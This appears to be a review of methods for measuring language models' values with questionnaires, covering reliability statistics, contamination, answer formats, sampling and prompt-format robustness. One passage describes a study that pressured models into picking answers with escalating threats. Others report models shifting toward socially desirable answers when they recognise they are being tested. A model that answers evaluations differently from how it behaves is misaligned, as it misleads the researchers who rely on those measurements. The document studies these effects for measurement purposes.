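# Measuring the values of language models with questionnaires: reliability, link to behaviour, and the role of instruction following

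## What a value questionnaire measures in people and in language models

A value questionnaire is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to infer how much a respondent cares about each of several values, such as security, wealth or the welfare of others. Psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people. More recently, researchers have also given them to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and interpreted the answers as the model's values. Each question or statement in a questionnaire is called an item. A self-report is what a respondent reports about itself, which for a language model is the text it produces in answer to the items.

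The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) describes imaginary people in a sentence or two and asks how similar each one is to the respondent. One item reads, "It is important to her to take care of people she is close to." In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave six models a 57-item version and told them to rate each item from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me), without explaining their ratings. If a model rated the item above 6, a researcher would count that rating towards benevolence. If the other benevolence items also drew high ratings, the researcher would conclude that the model values caring for others.

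That conclusion goes beyond the digit itself and rests on the assumptions that the model would print much the same number in another session or under a slightly different prompt, and that the number is related to what the model writes when a user asks whether to move back home for an ailing parent. Psychologists have spent decades testing the corresponding assumptions for people, and have found considerably weaker support for them than the popularity of the questionnaires might suggest.

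### Schwartz's ten values and the World Values Survey

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, developed the PVQ. He defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter arguing for a value scale in the European Social Survey, he derives ten values from what individuals need as organisms, what they need to cooperate, and what groups need to survive.

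| Value | Goal | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Shared by self-enhancement and openness |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | Openness to change |
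| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability, personal and social | Conservation |

The list forms a circle, so security is also next to power. Neighbouring values serve compatible goals and opposite values conflict. For example, pursuing personal success often gets in the way of helping a friend in need. This structure makes the theory testable. If religious people score highest on tradition, their scores on the other values should fall off steadily in both directions around the circle. Schwartz reports that samples from 67 nations fit the circular structure. A later version of the theory, which Rozen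 and colleagues used, divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

In Schwartz's earlier questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate abstract terms such as "social justice" as guiding principles. Respondents with little schooling found this hard. The PVQ replaces the terms with portraits of people, and respondents aren't told that it is about values.

The World Values Survey, a series of national surveys running since 1981, instead asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family, work, politics and morality. Researchers use it with models because it provides human answers for each country. But most of its questions ask for opinions on specific issues, and Schwartz's chapter warns against inferring basic values from such opinions, because several values can underlie any one of them. His example is a short scale by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, which is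 also part of the World Values Survey. It asks which goals a country should put first and sorts respondents into materialists and postmaterialists. Their answers reflected the economy as well as their values. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the option "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs option produced more of them when unemployment was high, and the prices option produced more when inflation was high.

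### From answers to a value profile

Here are two invented respondents, each answering two items for each of three values on the 1-to-6 scale.

| Respondent | Benevolence | Power | Security | Mean of all six answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 5 | 3, 2 | 5, 3 | 4.0 |
| B | 5, 4 | 2, 1 | 4, 2 | 3.0 |

A's average for benevolence is 5.5 and B's is 4.5, so A looks more benevolent. But B rates everything a point lower. To remove such habits, researchers subtract the respondent's overall mean $M$ from the mean $m_v$ for each value:

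$$c_v = m_v - M$$

After centring, both respondents score +1.5 for benevolence, −1.5 for power and 0 for security. These centred scores are the value profile. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how people judge a chatbot's reading of their values, uses the same scoring for the 57-item PVQ, which has three items for each of 19 values.

Centring preserves only the relative priorities among values, so a model that prints 5 for every item and a model that prints 2 for every item both get zero on every value. Because the centred scores must balance out, a higher score on one value also lowers the scores on others.

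### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or changes irrelevant details. Validity is how well a score reflects what the researcher takes it to measure, including whether it predicts relevant behaviour.

Cronbach's alpha is the usual statistic for whether items meant for the same value go together. For $k$ items,

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_T^2}\right)$$

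where $s_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to item $i$ across respondents and $s_T^2$ is the variance of the respondents' totals. If the items rise and fall together, the totals spread out far more than the single items do, and alpha approaches 1. If the items have nothing to do with one another, alpha sits near 0. Length matters a lot here: two equally variable items that correlate at .40 give an alpha of .57, while five such items give .77.

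Short questionnaires have low internal consistency even with people. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) lists average alphas for the ten values of .57 with the 21-item PVQ, .64 with the 40-item version and .77 with the 57-item version. The alphas are low partly because Schwartz deliberately picked items that cover different sides of a value (one power item is about wealth, another about giving orders). He admits in the earlier chapter, when discussing the two-item scores, "Frankly, I do not know what level of reliability to use as a criterion."

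Alpha is harder to apply to language models because it requires variation between respondents, and a single model may give the same answers every time. Researchers therefore treat different models, or different prompts to one model, as the respondents. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark whose documentation tabulates reliability evidence for earlier instruments, lists alphas from .76 to .96 for Value Portrait, a set of realistic queries with candidate replies that was tested on 44 models. High alphas of this kind mean that a model which rates one power item higher than other models do tends to rate the other power items higher too, but they do not show that any one model's score is stable.

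Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$ (rho), compares two orderings. If $d$ is the difference between a value's rank in one list and its rank in the other, and $n$ is the number of values, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings give a $\rho$ of 1 and reversed rankings give −1. With ten values, swapping first and second place leaves $\rho$ at .99. Moving the top value to the bottom, which raises every other value one place, lowers it to .45. Rozen and colleagues used this statistic to compare each model's ranking of the 19 values with a human ranking from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

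The third statistic is the test–retest correlation. Respondents fill in the questionnaire twice, and the researcher computes the Pearson correlation $r$ between their first and second scores. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position and 0 if the first score does not help predict the second. In the student samples that Schwartz describes, it ranged from .66 to .88 over two weeks in Israel and from .62 to .82 over six weeks in Germany. For a model, simply repeating the questionnaire can tell us very little, because a second run mostly reproduces the first when the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, is zero. A more informative repeat changes something that should not affect the answers, such as the order of the options.

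None of these statistics establishes validity. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of evidence for it. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. For Schwartz's values, one check is whether the scores reproduce the circle. Concurrent validity is agreement with another measure of the same thing taken at the same time. For instance, when Israeli students answered both the PVQ and the older Schwartz Value Survey, the correlations between the two scores for the same value ranged from .44 to .70. Predictive validity is how well the scores predict behaviour or outcomes.

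Consistent answers to a value questionnaire don't show that the respondent holds the value. For example, a ten-line program could print 6 whenever an item contains "care", "help" or "loyal", and 2 otherwise. Its answers would never change, and its answers to the benevolence items would agree perfectly with one another, but it would have no tendency to help anyone.

Real models may be less extreme, but they show the same pattern. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, ranked the ten values for eight openly available models with the 40-item PVQ and again with the 21-item PVQ. The two rankings agreed well, with an average $\rho$ of .74. They then took the Value Portrait replies, which human raters' answers had tied to particular values, and computed the probability each model assigned to each reply. Rankings based on these probabilities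 had an average correlation of only .31 with the 40-item PVQ rankings, ranging from −.08 to .72 across models. Probabilities of ready-made replies are not the same as what a model would write unprompted, so this result does not establish how models behave, but it does show that agreement between two questionnaires is no substitute for comparing them with a different kind of measure.

Low reliability limits how valid a score can be. In classical test theory, a score with reliability .57 cannot be expected to correlate above $\sqrt{.57} \approx .75$ with any other variable, even one measured without error.

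### Base models, instruction tuning and instruction following

A base model has learned only to continue text, which it does by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. After a PVQ item, the most likely continuation might be a rating, another item or a paragraph from a psychology textbook. Researchers can still obtain a rating by comparing the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6. But those probabilities depend on what sort of document the prompt resembles, and anyone could have filled in that document, so it is unclear whom the "me" in "like me" refers to.

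Instruction tuning is further training that makes a model answer requests. Developers typically begin with supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce good replies to sample requests. Many then add preference training, in which people or another model compare replies and the model learns to produce the preferred kind more often. The resulting model writes as an assistant with a fairly consistent manner, so "like me" has something to refer to. But preference training also favours replies that judges like, and they would probably like a 6 for looking after loved ones. The 6 could reflect a general tendency in the model's writing or just a learned way of describing an assistant.

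Instruction following is the ability to do what a prompt asks, including keeping to a required answer format. Instruction tuning improves this ability, though some tuned models still follow instructions better than others. A questionnaire depends on it because a model that lectures or declines instead of answering yields no score. Song and colleagues dropped their smallest model from one experiment because it too often gave no usable answer when told to answer as a described person. Strong instruction following also causes a problem, because a prompt can get the model to express almost any set of values.

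### How well self-reports predict what people do

Schwartz took seriously the possibility that people merely pay lip service to values, and he answered it by pointing to the link between values and behaviour. The fullest early test of that link used the act frequency approach. In this approach, researchers first choose behaviours that should express each value, then measure people's values and how often they do these things (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019, *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*). Each behaviour correlated most strongly with the value it was supposed to express.

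Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found that the link between values and the behaviours that express them was strong for stimulation and tradition, moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. They suggest that social norms explain the difference, because if nearly everyone feels bound to help a sick relative, helping reveals little about who values benevolence most. Benevolence scores are among the weakest predictors of a person's conduct, so there is no human precedent for treating a model's high score, such as the invented 6 above, as a forecast of its behaviour.

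Schwartz's chapter reports that among 200 Israeli students, tradition correlated at .48 with religiosity, and power at .42 with problems of domineering behaviour. It also reports that among 3,210 South Africans, the strongest correlation between any value and alcohol use was −.18, for tradition. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues write that earlier research usually found weak to moderate relations between values and behaviour, and propose that the relation is stronger in people who consider the value more important.

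*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites two further benchmarks from outside value research. In reviews of human studies, broad personality traits rarely correlate above about .20 with specific behaviours, while the intention to do a specific thing correlates at about .47 with doing it. Squaring these correlations shows that traits rarely account for more than about 4% of the variation in behaviour, compared with about 22% for intentions. The reason for the difference also applies to values. A personality item such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" doesn't specify a situation, whereas an intention item from the same paper does, "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully."

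A single act also depends on the situation and on other values that happen to be at stake. Skimina and colleagues point out that someone who prizes benevolence does not act benevolently on every occasion but is more sensitive to occasions that call for it. Over many acts the accidents partly cancel. If a trait correlates at $r$ with each of $n$ acts, and the acts correlate at $q$ with one another, the trait's correlation with their total is

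$$r_n = \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)q}}$$

With $r = .20$ and $q = .10$, the correlation with a total of twenty acts is .53. Researchers should therefore test a broad value score across many varied situations. If they want to predict one particular act, they would do better to ask about that act.

A model's value score shouldn't be accepted without testing it against behaviour, but it would be unfair to reject the score because it correlates at only .20 with a single choice, when human trait scores do no better. The human figures compare people with one another, whereas the .31 from Song and colleagues compares two rankings of ten values inside one model, so they aren't directly comparable. A comparable test needs many models, which is hard to arrange. To differ from zero at the usual 5% level, a correlation has to reach about .71 with eight models and about .30 with 44. Detecting a correlation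 of .20 takes at least roughly a hundred respondents, and models from the same developer hardly count as independent ones. Kocielnik and colleagues instead ran each model under about 54 combinations of settings and prompts. This yields more data, but it tests whether a model's behaviour shifts along with its self-report when the conditions change, which is a different question.

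## Choosing the questions and recording the answers

Before testing a model, a researcher has to choose the questions, decide which answers to allow and define what counts as the model's answer. Each decision can change the resulting value profile.

### Existing questionnaires and what models know about them

A questionnaire written for people comes with a theory, a scoring key and often thousands of human answers for comparison. Of the fourteen earlier instruments that *GYROval* reviews, five are human questionnaires given directly to models, five use newly written items, and four draw on established test batteries, survey waves or other researchers' item banks.

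Questions written for people usually have to be changed before they are put to a model. World Values Survey interviewers ask about income, health and personal experience, which a model doesn't have. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, dropped such questions and made others less personal, for example by replacing "your life" with "human life", so that models would decline to answer less often. The rewording probably works, but it also changes the question, because a model can rate how important family is in human life by reporting what most people think, without describing itself.

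Models may also have seen the questionnaires before, because items and scoring keys appear in papers and online repositories that developers use as training data. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, gave 21 models five tasks on each of four questionnaires. These are the averages for the 40-item PVQ:

| Task | Measure | Average |
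|---|---|---|
| Recite an item, given its number | Character edits needed, divided by average item length (0 is perfect) | 1.155 |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword | Share correct | .587 |
| Name the value an item measures | F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms (1 is perfect) | .920 |
| State how many points each answer earns | Average error in points | .123 |
| Choose the answer that earns a target score | Average error in points | .354 |

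The models could hardly recite the PVQ. Some declined on copyright grounds, and even the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored .62. They did much better with the keywords, where GPT-5 got 85% right. In the target-score task, the prompt gave the item, the value it measures and a target score, which was the lowest, middle or highest possible. GPT-5 missed the target by .02 points on average and Llama 3.1 405B by .92, while GLM-4.5 and two Qwen3 models never missed.

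Han and colleagues interpret this as strong contamination, but most of the results don't require memory. A model that had never seen the PVQ could infer that an item about taking care of people measures benevolence. If the target score is 6, it only has to infer that "very much like me" earns the most points. The keyword task is better evidence of contamination, although the PVQ's portraits often repeat a point, which makes a missing word easier to guess. Running the tasks on newly written items would have helped to separate memory from comprehension, but the study didn't do this.

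The target-score results show that many models can produce almost any PVQ score on request, but not that they aim for a flattering score without being asked. A model may still recognise what an item is about. New items solve the memory problem but don't prevent this recognition, so some researchers also reword items to hide the value being measured.

### Ratings or comparisons

On a rating scale, a model can rate everything as important, and centring the scores can't recover distinctions that the ratings don't contain. In a pairwise comparison, the model is asked to choose which of two values, or two courses of action, should come first. Ten values make 45 pairs and 19 make 171, or twice as many if each pair appears in both orders.

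To turn the choices into scores, researchers can use the same kind of formula as chess ratings. Each value $i$ gets a score $u_i$, and the probability that the model chooses value $i$ over value $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

If a model picks benevolence over power in 75% of trials, benevolence scores $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ higher. As with centred ratings, only the differences between scores are meaningful. Comparisons can also exaggerate these differences, because a model that picks benevolence every time gets an infinite gap for that pair, even if it would have rated the two values almost equally.

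Comparisons offer some protection against answers that merely look good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), a study of personality rather than values, pairs statements that are about equally flattering, so the respondent can't look better by choosing one over the other. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how flattering each statement was 30 times, and their average ratings correlated at .993. However, rating scales make it easier to compare models with human data, because the PVQ and most World Values Survey questions use them.

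The two formats can also lead to the same conclusion. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 scenarios and choose among three ways of handling emotions at work. More conscientious characters expressed their real feelings less, and this association held when the model instead rated each strategy from 1 to 5 ($\rho = -.516$). The study tested only one model and measured emotional strategies rather than values, so it is only weak evidence that the two formats would agree in value questionnaires.

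### One item or the whole questionnaire

A model can answer a whole questionnaire in one conversation, as people normally do in one sitting, or answer each item in a fresh conversation. In a single conversation, the prompt for each new item includes all the earlier answers, so the model can stay consistent by continuing its own pattern. The earlier items also give it more evidence that it is taking a test.

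*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) varied the number of personality items in each prompt. As the number rose, GPT-4's answers moved towards the socially desirable end of the scale, and Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2 showed the same bias. The study didn't measure values, but the effect doesn't seem specific to personality.

Asking each question in a fresh conversation avoids this. It is also closer to ordinary use, since few users ask forty questions about values in a row. But a researcher then can't treat one run as one respondent and test which answers correlate, which is why Libovický used a single conversation.

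### Forced choices, neutral answers and refusals

A forced-choice question allows only the listed options, with no neutral answer and no way to decline. This format suits large studies because it gives a score for every item. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that fixed options are a workable basis for large-scale comparison, but acknowledges that they miss much of what an open answer would contain.

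*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, early 2024), an influential critique, examined the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that measures political opinions rather than basic values. Respondents must agree or disagree, strongly or not, with each of its 62 propositions. Of twelve earlier studies that had given the quiz to language models, ten used prompts designed to make the model pick an option.

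Röttger and colleagues first left that instruction out. Across ten models, the share of valid answers ranged from zero, for Zephyr and three GPT models, to 76% for an early version of Mistral 7B. They then read 100 of the invalid answers and found that only 6 refused to give any answer. In 95 the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it argued both sides, so a forced format would mostly have suppressed balanced answers.

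Next they added increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a claim that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied and GPT-4 hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models obeyed plain instructions but stopped giving valid answers when the threats were added. So whether a model received a political score depended partly on how it responded to pressure.

In the last experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral wrote free text, such as a blog post, though the prompt still required a clear stance. The majority answer changed from agreement in the multiple-choice format to disagreement in the text on 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral. Most of these changes moved the models towards right-wing and libertarian positions, but because no majority answer changed from disagreement to agreement, the shift may be due more to a general tendency to agree or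 disagree in a given format than to politics.

Later work has confirmed the instability, but the refusal rates look out of date. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) again found strong effects of prompt variation, and reproduced its findings on a second quiz, the 8 Values Test. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave six recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI 18 choices between two named values. In English, they refused between 0% and 5.1% of the time. Earlier work used different questions and prompts, so comparing the rates doesn't give a precise trend. Low refusal rates also don't show that the problem has gone away, because a model that would argue both sides if it could may now pick one.

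Letting models say that they are indifferent can overturn a result. Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten lives in Nigeria. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, let a model say that it was indifferent, Mazeika and colleagues' main findings did not replicate. A forced choice turns even a negligible lean into a preference, and the lean may come from something as trivial as which option appears first.

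The wider evidence on forced choice is mixed. According to the review in *GYROval*, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that forced answers became almost random after corrections for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural patterns when models could answer freely, whereas Moore and colleagues found multiple-choice and open answers relatively consistent.

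A neutral option also has a drawback, since a cautious model can choose it every time and leave nothing to score. The best compromise is probably to ask first without forcing a choice, count the neutral answers, balanced answers and refusals, and publish those counts next to any scores from forced choices.

### First tokens and written answers

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The cheapest way to read an answer is to look at the probabilities for the first token of the reply and ignore everything except the option labels. If $l_k$ is the model's raw score for label $k$, the probability of that answer is

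$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

where the sum covers only the valid labels. One pass through the model gives a full distribution, and the method works even with base models.

Reading only the first token can give the wrong answer, as in this invented example. A prompt asks how important tradition is, with the options A (very), B (fairly) and C (not very). The probabilities for the first token are .70 for "Sure", .20 for "As", .06 for "C", .03 for "A" and .01 for "B". Rescaling the three letters to sum to 100% gives C 60%, A 30% and B 10%, so the researcher records C. But the model's full reply is "Sure, I would choose A." The rescaling left out the 90% of the probability on "Sure" and "As" and used only the 10% on replies that open with a bare letter.

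Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's first token disagrees with its written answer. They gave six instruction-tuned models 414 opinion questions from Pew surveys, each with the options in ten different orders. The two disagreed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained much of the disagreement, but not all. Telling the models to start with a letter usually reduced it.

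Including an example to show the required format often distorted the results. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token reading for the largest Llama 2 model was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest written instruction.

Several methods try to avoid these problems:

- **Answer prefix.** The researcher starts the reply with words such as "My answer is", so that a label should come next.
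- **Sequence perplexity.** The researcher scores the whole option, such as "A. Very important", rather than its label. Perplexity measures how unexpected a string of tokens is to the model, and the method gives each option a probability proportional to the inverse of its perplexity.
- **Written text.** The model replies normally and a person or program identifies the chosen option. This takes more work than it sounds. In Wang and colleagues' tests, simple text matching classified only 55% of replies correctly, while a classifier trained on labelled replies reached 99%.
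- **Constrained output.** Software blocks every token that would not lead to a permitted answer. Every reply is then valid, but a refusal leaves no trace.

Song and colleagues computed probabilities for the Value Portrait replies without listing the replies in the prompt. Methods that rely on probabilities often can't be used with commercial models, because providers may reveal probabilities for only the most likely tokens or for none.

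### Which reading is most stable

*Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers to multiple-choice questions changed less than answers read from the first token when the prompt changed. The two methods were about equally stable only for Mistral, whose first tokens matched its written answers.

Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, tested whether text answers keep their advantage when the questions are about values. Using 206 questions from the World Values Survey, they compared first-token probabilities, sequence perplexity and written text on models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used three prompt styles, reversed the answer labels, and replaced letter labels with numbers. For each change, they recorded how often the top answer switched and how far the distribution of answers moved.

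In the Llama and Qwen families, answers taken from the written text changed less than first-token answers when the options were altered, but neither method was consistently more stable across prompt styles. Sequence perplexity was the most stable method overall, and larger models were more stable with every method. Which token the researchers read could matter more than these differences. Some models put most of their probability on " A" with a leading space, which is a different token from "A", and reading the wrong one could change more than half of the answers.

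There are two reasons to be careful with the ranking of methods. First, one of the three prompt styles included a sample question with the answer "D. Fish", and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that models may copy the letter from a sample answer. Second, when a written reply contained no valid option, Shen and colleagues divided its weight equally among all the options, which treats a refusal as if the model had no leaning.

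A stable measurement can still be uninformative, so Shen and colleagues also asked the models to rate actions in everyday situations, such as taking in a spouse's elderly parents or looking for an assisted living facility instead. Correlations between these ratings and the measured values were mostly between .1 and .3, although those for written text reached about .4 for two Qwen models. The ratings are opinions about a described person's actions, so these correlations don't measure the link between the models' values and their own behaviour.

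A larger comparison favours text and constrained output much more clearly. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, generated 32 million answers with eight methods. Their models were predicting the political attitudes of described people in the United States and Germany, so the study didn't measure the models' own values. It did test whether answers survived when the options appeared as words or letters, in the original or reversed order. The measure was Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. These are the results for models with 32 to 70 billion parameters:

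| Method | Kappa |
|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | .27 |
| Answer prefix | .32 |
| Constrained choice | .74 |
| Constrained choice after written reasoning | .69 |
| Free text, then classified by the same model | .76 |

Detailed descriptions of people may have helped here by giving the models more to base an answer on. But these results, together with the mismatches that Wang and colleagues found, make first-token probabilities hard to justify for a chat model when its written answers are available. Sequence perplexity looks like the better choice for base models, which may not answer in a usable form.

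### Sampling and reasoning before answering

A written answer also depends on how the software selects each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repeated runs can reveal a distribution of answers, but a few runs aren't enough. If one of two options has a 10% chance at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.7 reduces this to about 4%, and five samples will then miss that option 81% of the time.

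Libovický tested how much these choices matter with 143 World Values Survey questions in English, German and Czech. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered either directly with a number or after a step-by-step justification, and with either greedy decoding or sampling. The study then compared their answers with those of people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Czechia, Iran and China. Its simplest measure puts every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the squared difference between the model's answer and the human mean over all the questions. The differences from US respondents were:

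| Model | Direct, greedy | Direct, sampled | Step by step, greedy | Step by step, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | .098 | .073 | .088 | .059 |
| Mistral | .094 | .041 | .188 | .022 |
| EuroLLM | .165 | .059 | .130 | .125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | .082 | .074 | .199 | .062 |

For comparison, the difference between Americans and Britons is .009, and between Germans and Iranians it is .069. With step-by-step prompts, Mistral was about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other when its answers were sampled, but much further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians when it used greedy decoding.

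Sampling reduced the difference in all eight pairings of model and prompt. Some of this reduction may come from averaging, which tends to pull varied answers towards the middle of the scale, where many human averages lie. Step-by-step prompting was less dependable. Combined with sampling, it helped three models but made EuroLLM clearly worse. Ahnert and colleagues also found no consistent gain from reasoning.

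The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the full distributions of answers rather than their averages. For Llama 3 with direct prompts, sampling lowered the squared difference from .098 to .073 but raised the divergence from 1.71 to 2.99.

Both measures treat each question separately. In human surveys, though, answers come in bundles. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický's self-correlation distance tests whether a model's answers go together in the same way. It starts with the correlation between every pair of questions, calculated across people for the survey and across repeated conversations for the model. It then compares the two tables of correlations:

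$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(r_{ij}^{\text{model}} - r_{ij}^{\text{human}}\right)^2}$$

A distance of 0 would mean that the answers are linked in the same way, whatever their averages. The published values must involve some rescaling, since an unscaled table for 143 questions would have a norm of at least 12, so only comparisons between them are informative. Distances between countries ranged from .64 to .95, while those between models and people ranged from about 1.1 to 2.1. The Mistral setting that did best on average answers, with a value of .022, had a distance of 1.62. Its answers were also more strongly correlated with one another than people's are, so a model can match the average American on single questions without resembling a population of Americans.

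Asking all the questions in a single conversation may have contributed to this rigidity, because the model's earlier answers were in its context and could influence later ones. Shuffling the order of the questions within each conversation would be a better check than asking them in separate conversations. Separate conversations wouldn't settle the matter, because answers from independent runs have no reason to correlate.

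Libovický recommends at least 100 samples for stable averages, whereas most earlier studies used between one and ten. Greedy decoding, which sets the temperature to zero, doesn't reliably produce identical replies. *GYROval* cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of a large open model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. Taking more samples averages out the randomness of the replies but not the effects of a particular prompt. In an analysis by Žatuchin that *GYROval* also cites, going from one repeat to twenty raised a reliability coefficient only from .347 to .365.

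## Testing whether answers survive a change of format

A prompt format is everything about how a researcher presents an item except the item's meaning. It includes the order of the options, their labels, the wording of the instruction and the required form of the answer. If a value score changes when only the format changes, the score depends partly on the format, and researchers can measure how much.

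### Changing one feature at a time

The researcher starts with a standard version of each item and then writes other versions, each of which changes one feature.

| Feature | Standard version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | Benevolence first, power second | Power first, benevolence second |
| Labels | A, B, C, D | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Scale direction | From "very important" down | From "not at all important" up |
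| Answer form | The option's number | The option's full text |
| Paraphrase | "Which option do you prefer?" | "Which of these choices would you select?" |
| Language | English | Chinese |
| Preceding text | None | An unrelated programming task |
| Item order | As in the questionnaire | Shuffled |

It is hard to change a question's format without changing its meaning. New labels are unlikely to alter the meaning, but a translated item may be stronger or weaker than the original, and "select" doesn't mean quite the same as "prefer".

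Each version needs several runs, because a model that samples its words can answer the same prompt in two ways. Suppose the answers to one version vary from run to run with variance $s^2$. The mean of $R$ runs then has a variance of $s^2/R$ from chance alone. If the means of the different versions have a variance of $V$, the part due to format is roughly

$$V_{\text{format}} = V - \frac{s^2}{R}$$

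For example, if $s$ is .20 on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean of ten runs has a chance variance of .004. If the version means have a variance of .010, format accounts for the remaining .006, a standard deviation of about .08.

The last step is to compare the variation across formats with the difference the researcher wants to report. Suppose model A scores .70, .55, .62 and .48 on security under four formats, and model B scores .60, .46, .50 and .39. Neither model's individual score is trustworthy, since each varies by more than .20. But A scores .09 to .12 higher than B under every format, so the researcher can still report that A scores higher. The same check works for comparing two values within one model.

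Changing one feature at a time misses effects that appear only when features are combined. Reversing a scale might matter with numbered options but not with written ones. Testing every combination of eight two-version features takes 256 versions, and asking each item of a 57-item questionnaire ten times per version would need 145,920 requests. Testing a random sample of the combinations is a sensible compromise.

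Item order matters only when a model answers the items in the same conversation, where it can continue the pattern of its earlier answers. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) cites question order among the changes that shifted questionnaire results in earlier studies. If earlier answers influence later ones, Cronbach's alpha could also rise, because items for the same value would agree more closely than when the model answers each one separately. A researcher can check for this influence by comparing results from several shuffled orders.

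### The same number on a reversed scale

Khan and colleagues illustrate the effect of scale direction with the question "How important is religion in your life?" In the version they call ascending, 1 means "very important", 2 "rather important", 3 "not very important" and 4 "not at all important". The descending version reverses the order, so 2 means "not very important", and a model that answers 2 both times has given opposite answers.

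To compare the answers, the researcher converts both to one scale on which 0 means not at all important and 1 means very important. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Ascending answer | Descending answer | Importance scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | .67 and .33 | .50 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | .67 and .67 | .67 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | .50 |

Model Q rates religion "rather important" in both versions. P and R print the same number whatever it stands for, so each averages .50, which looks like a moderate view of religion. Neither model ever chose a middle answer, and the scale doesn't have one. Averaging the two versions is still useful when a model has a real leaning and a small preference for one position, because the position effect cancels. But the researcher should publish the gap between the two scores along with the average. That gap is 0 for Q, .33 for P and 1 for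 R.

If a model still answers 2 after researchers reverse the order of the options, it may favour either the digit or the second place in the list. To tell which, researchers must change the labels as well. They can also reverse the item's meaning instead of its options to separate response bias from content.

### How much reversing the options matters

Khan and colleagues ran this test on 180 survey questions, each with four ordered options. They used five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at temperature zero with three runs per query. They varied the direction of the scale and whether the model had to give the option's number or its full text. For comparison, they used human answers from 15 countries, which had a standard deviation between countries of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

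Every model changed its answers significantly, and the effect was often larger than the yardstick. Khan and colleagues define the effect as

$$E = |w_1 m_1 - w_2 m_2|$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the mean answers in the two formats, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the shares of all answers that come from each. When both shares are one half, $E$ is only half of the ordinary difference between the means. If they applied the formula as printed, an effect of .114 therefore corresponds to an average shift of about .23. A model that printed 2 for every question would shift by .33 when the scale reversed, giving an effect of .17.

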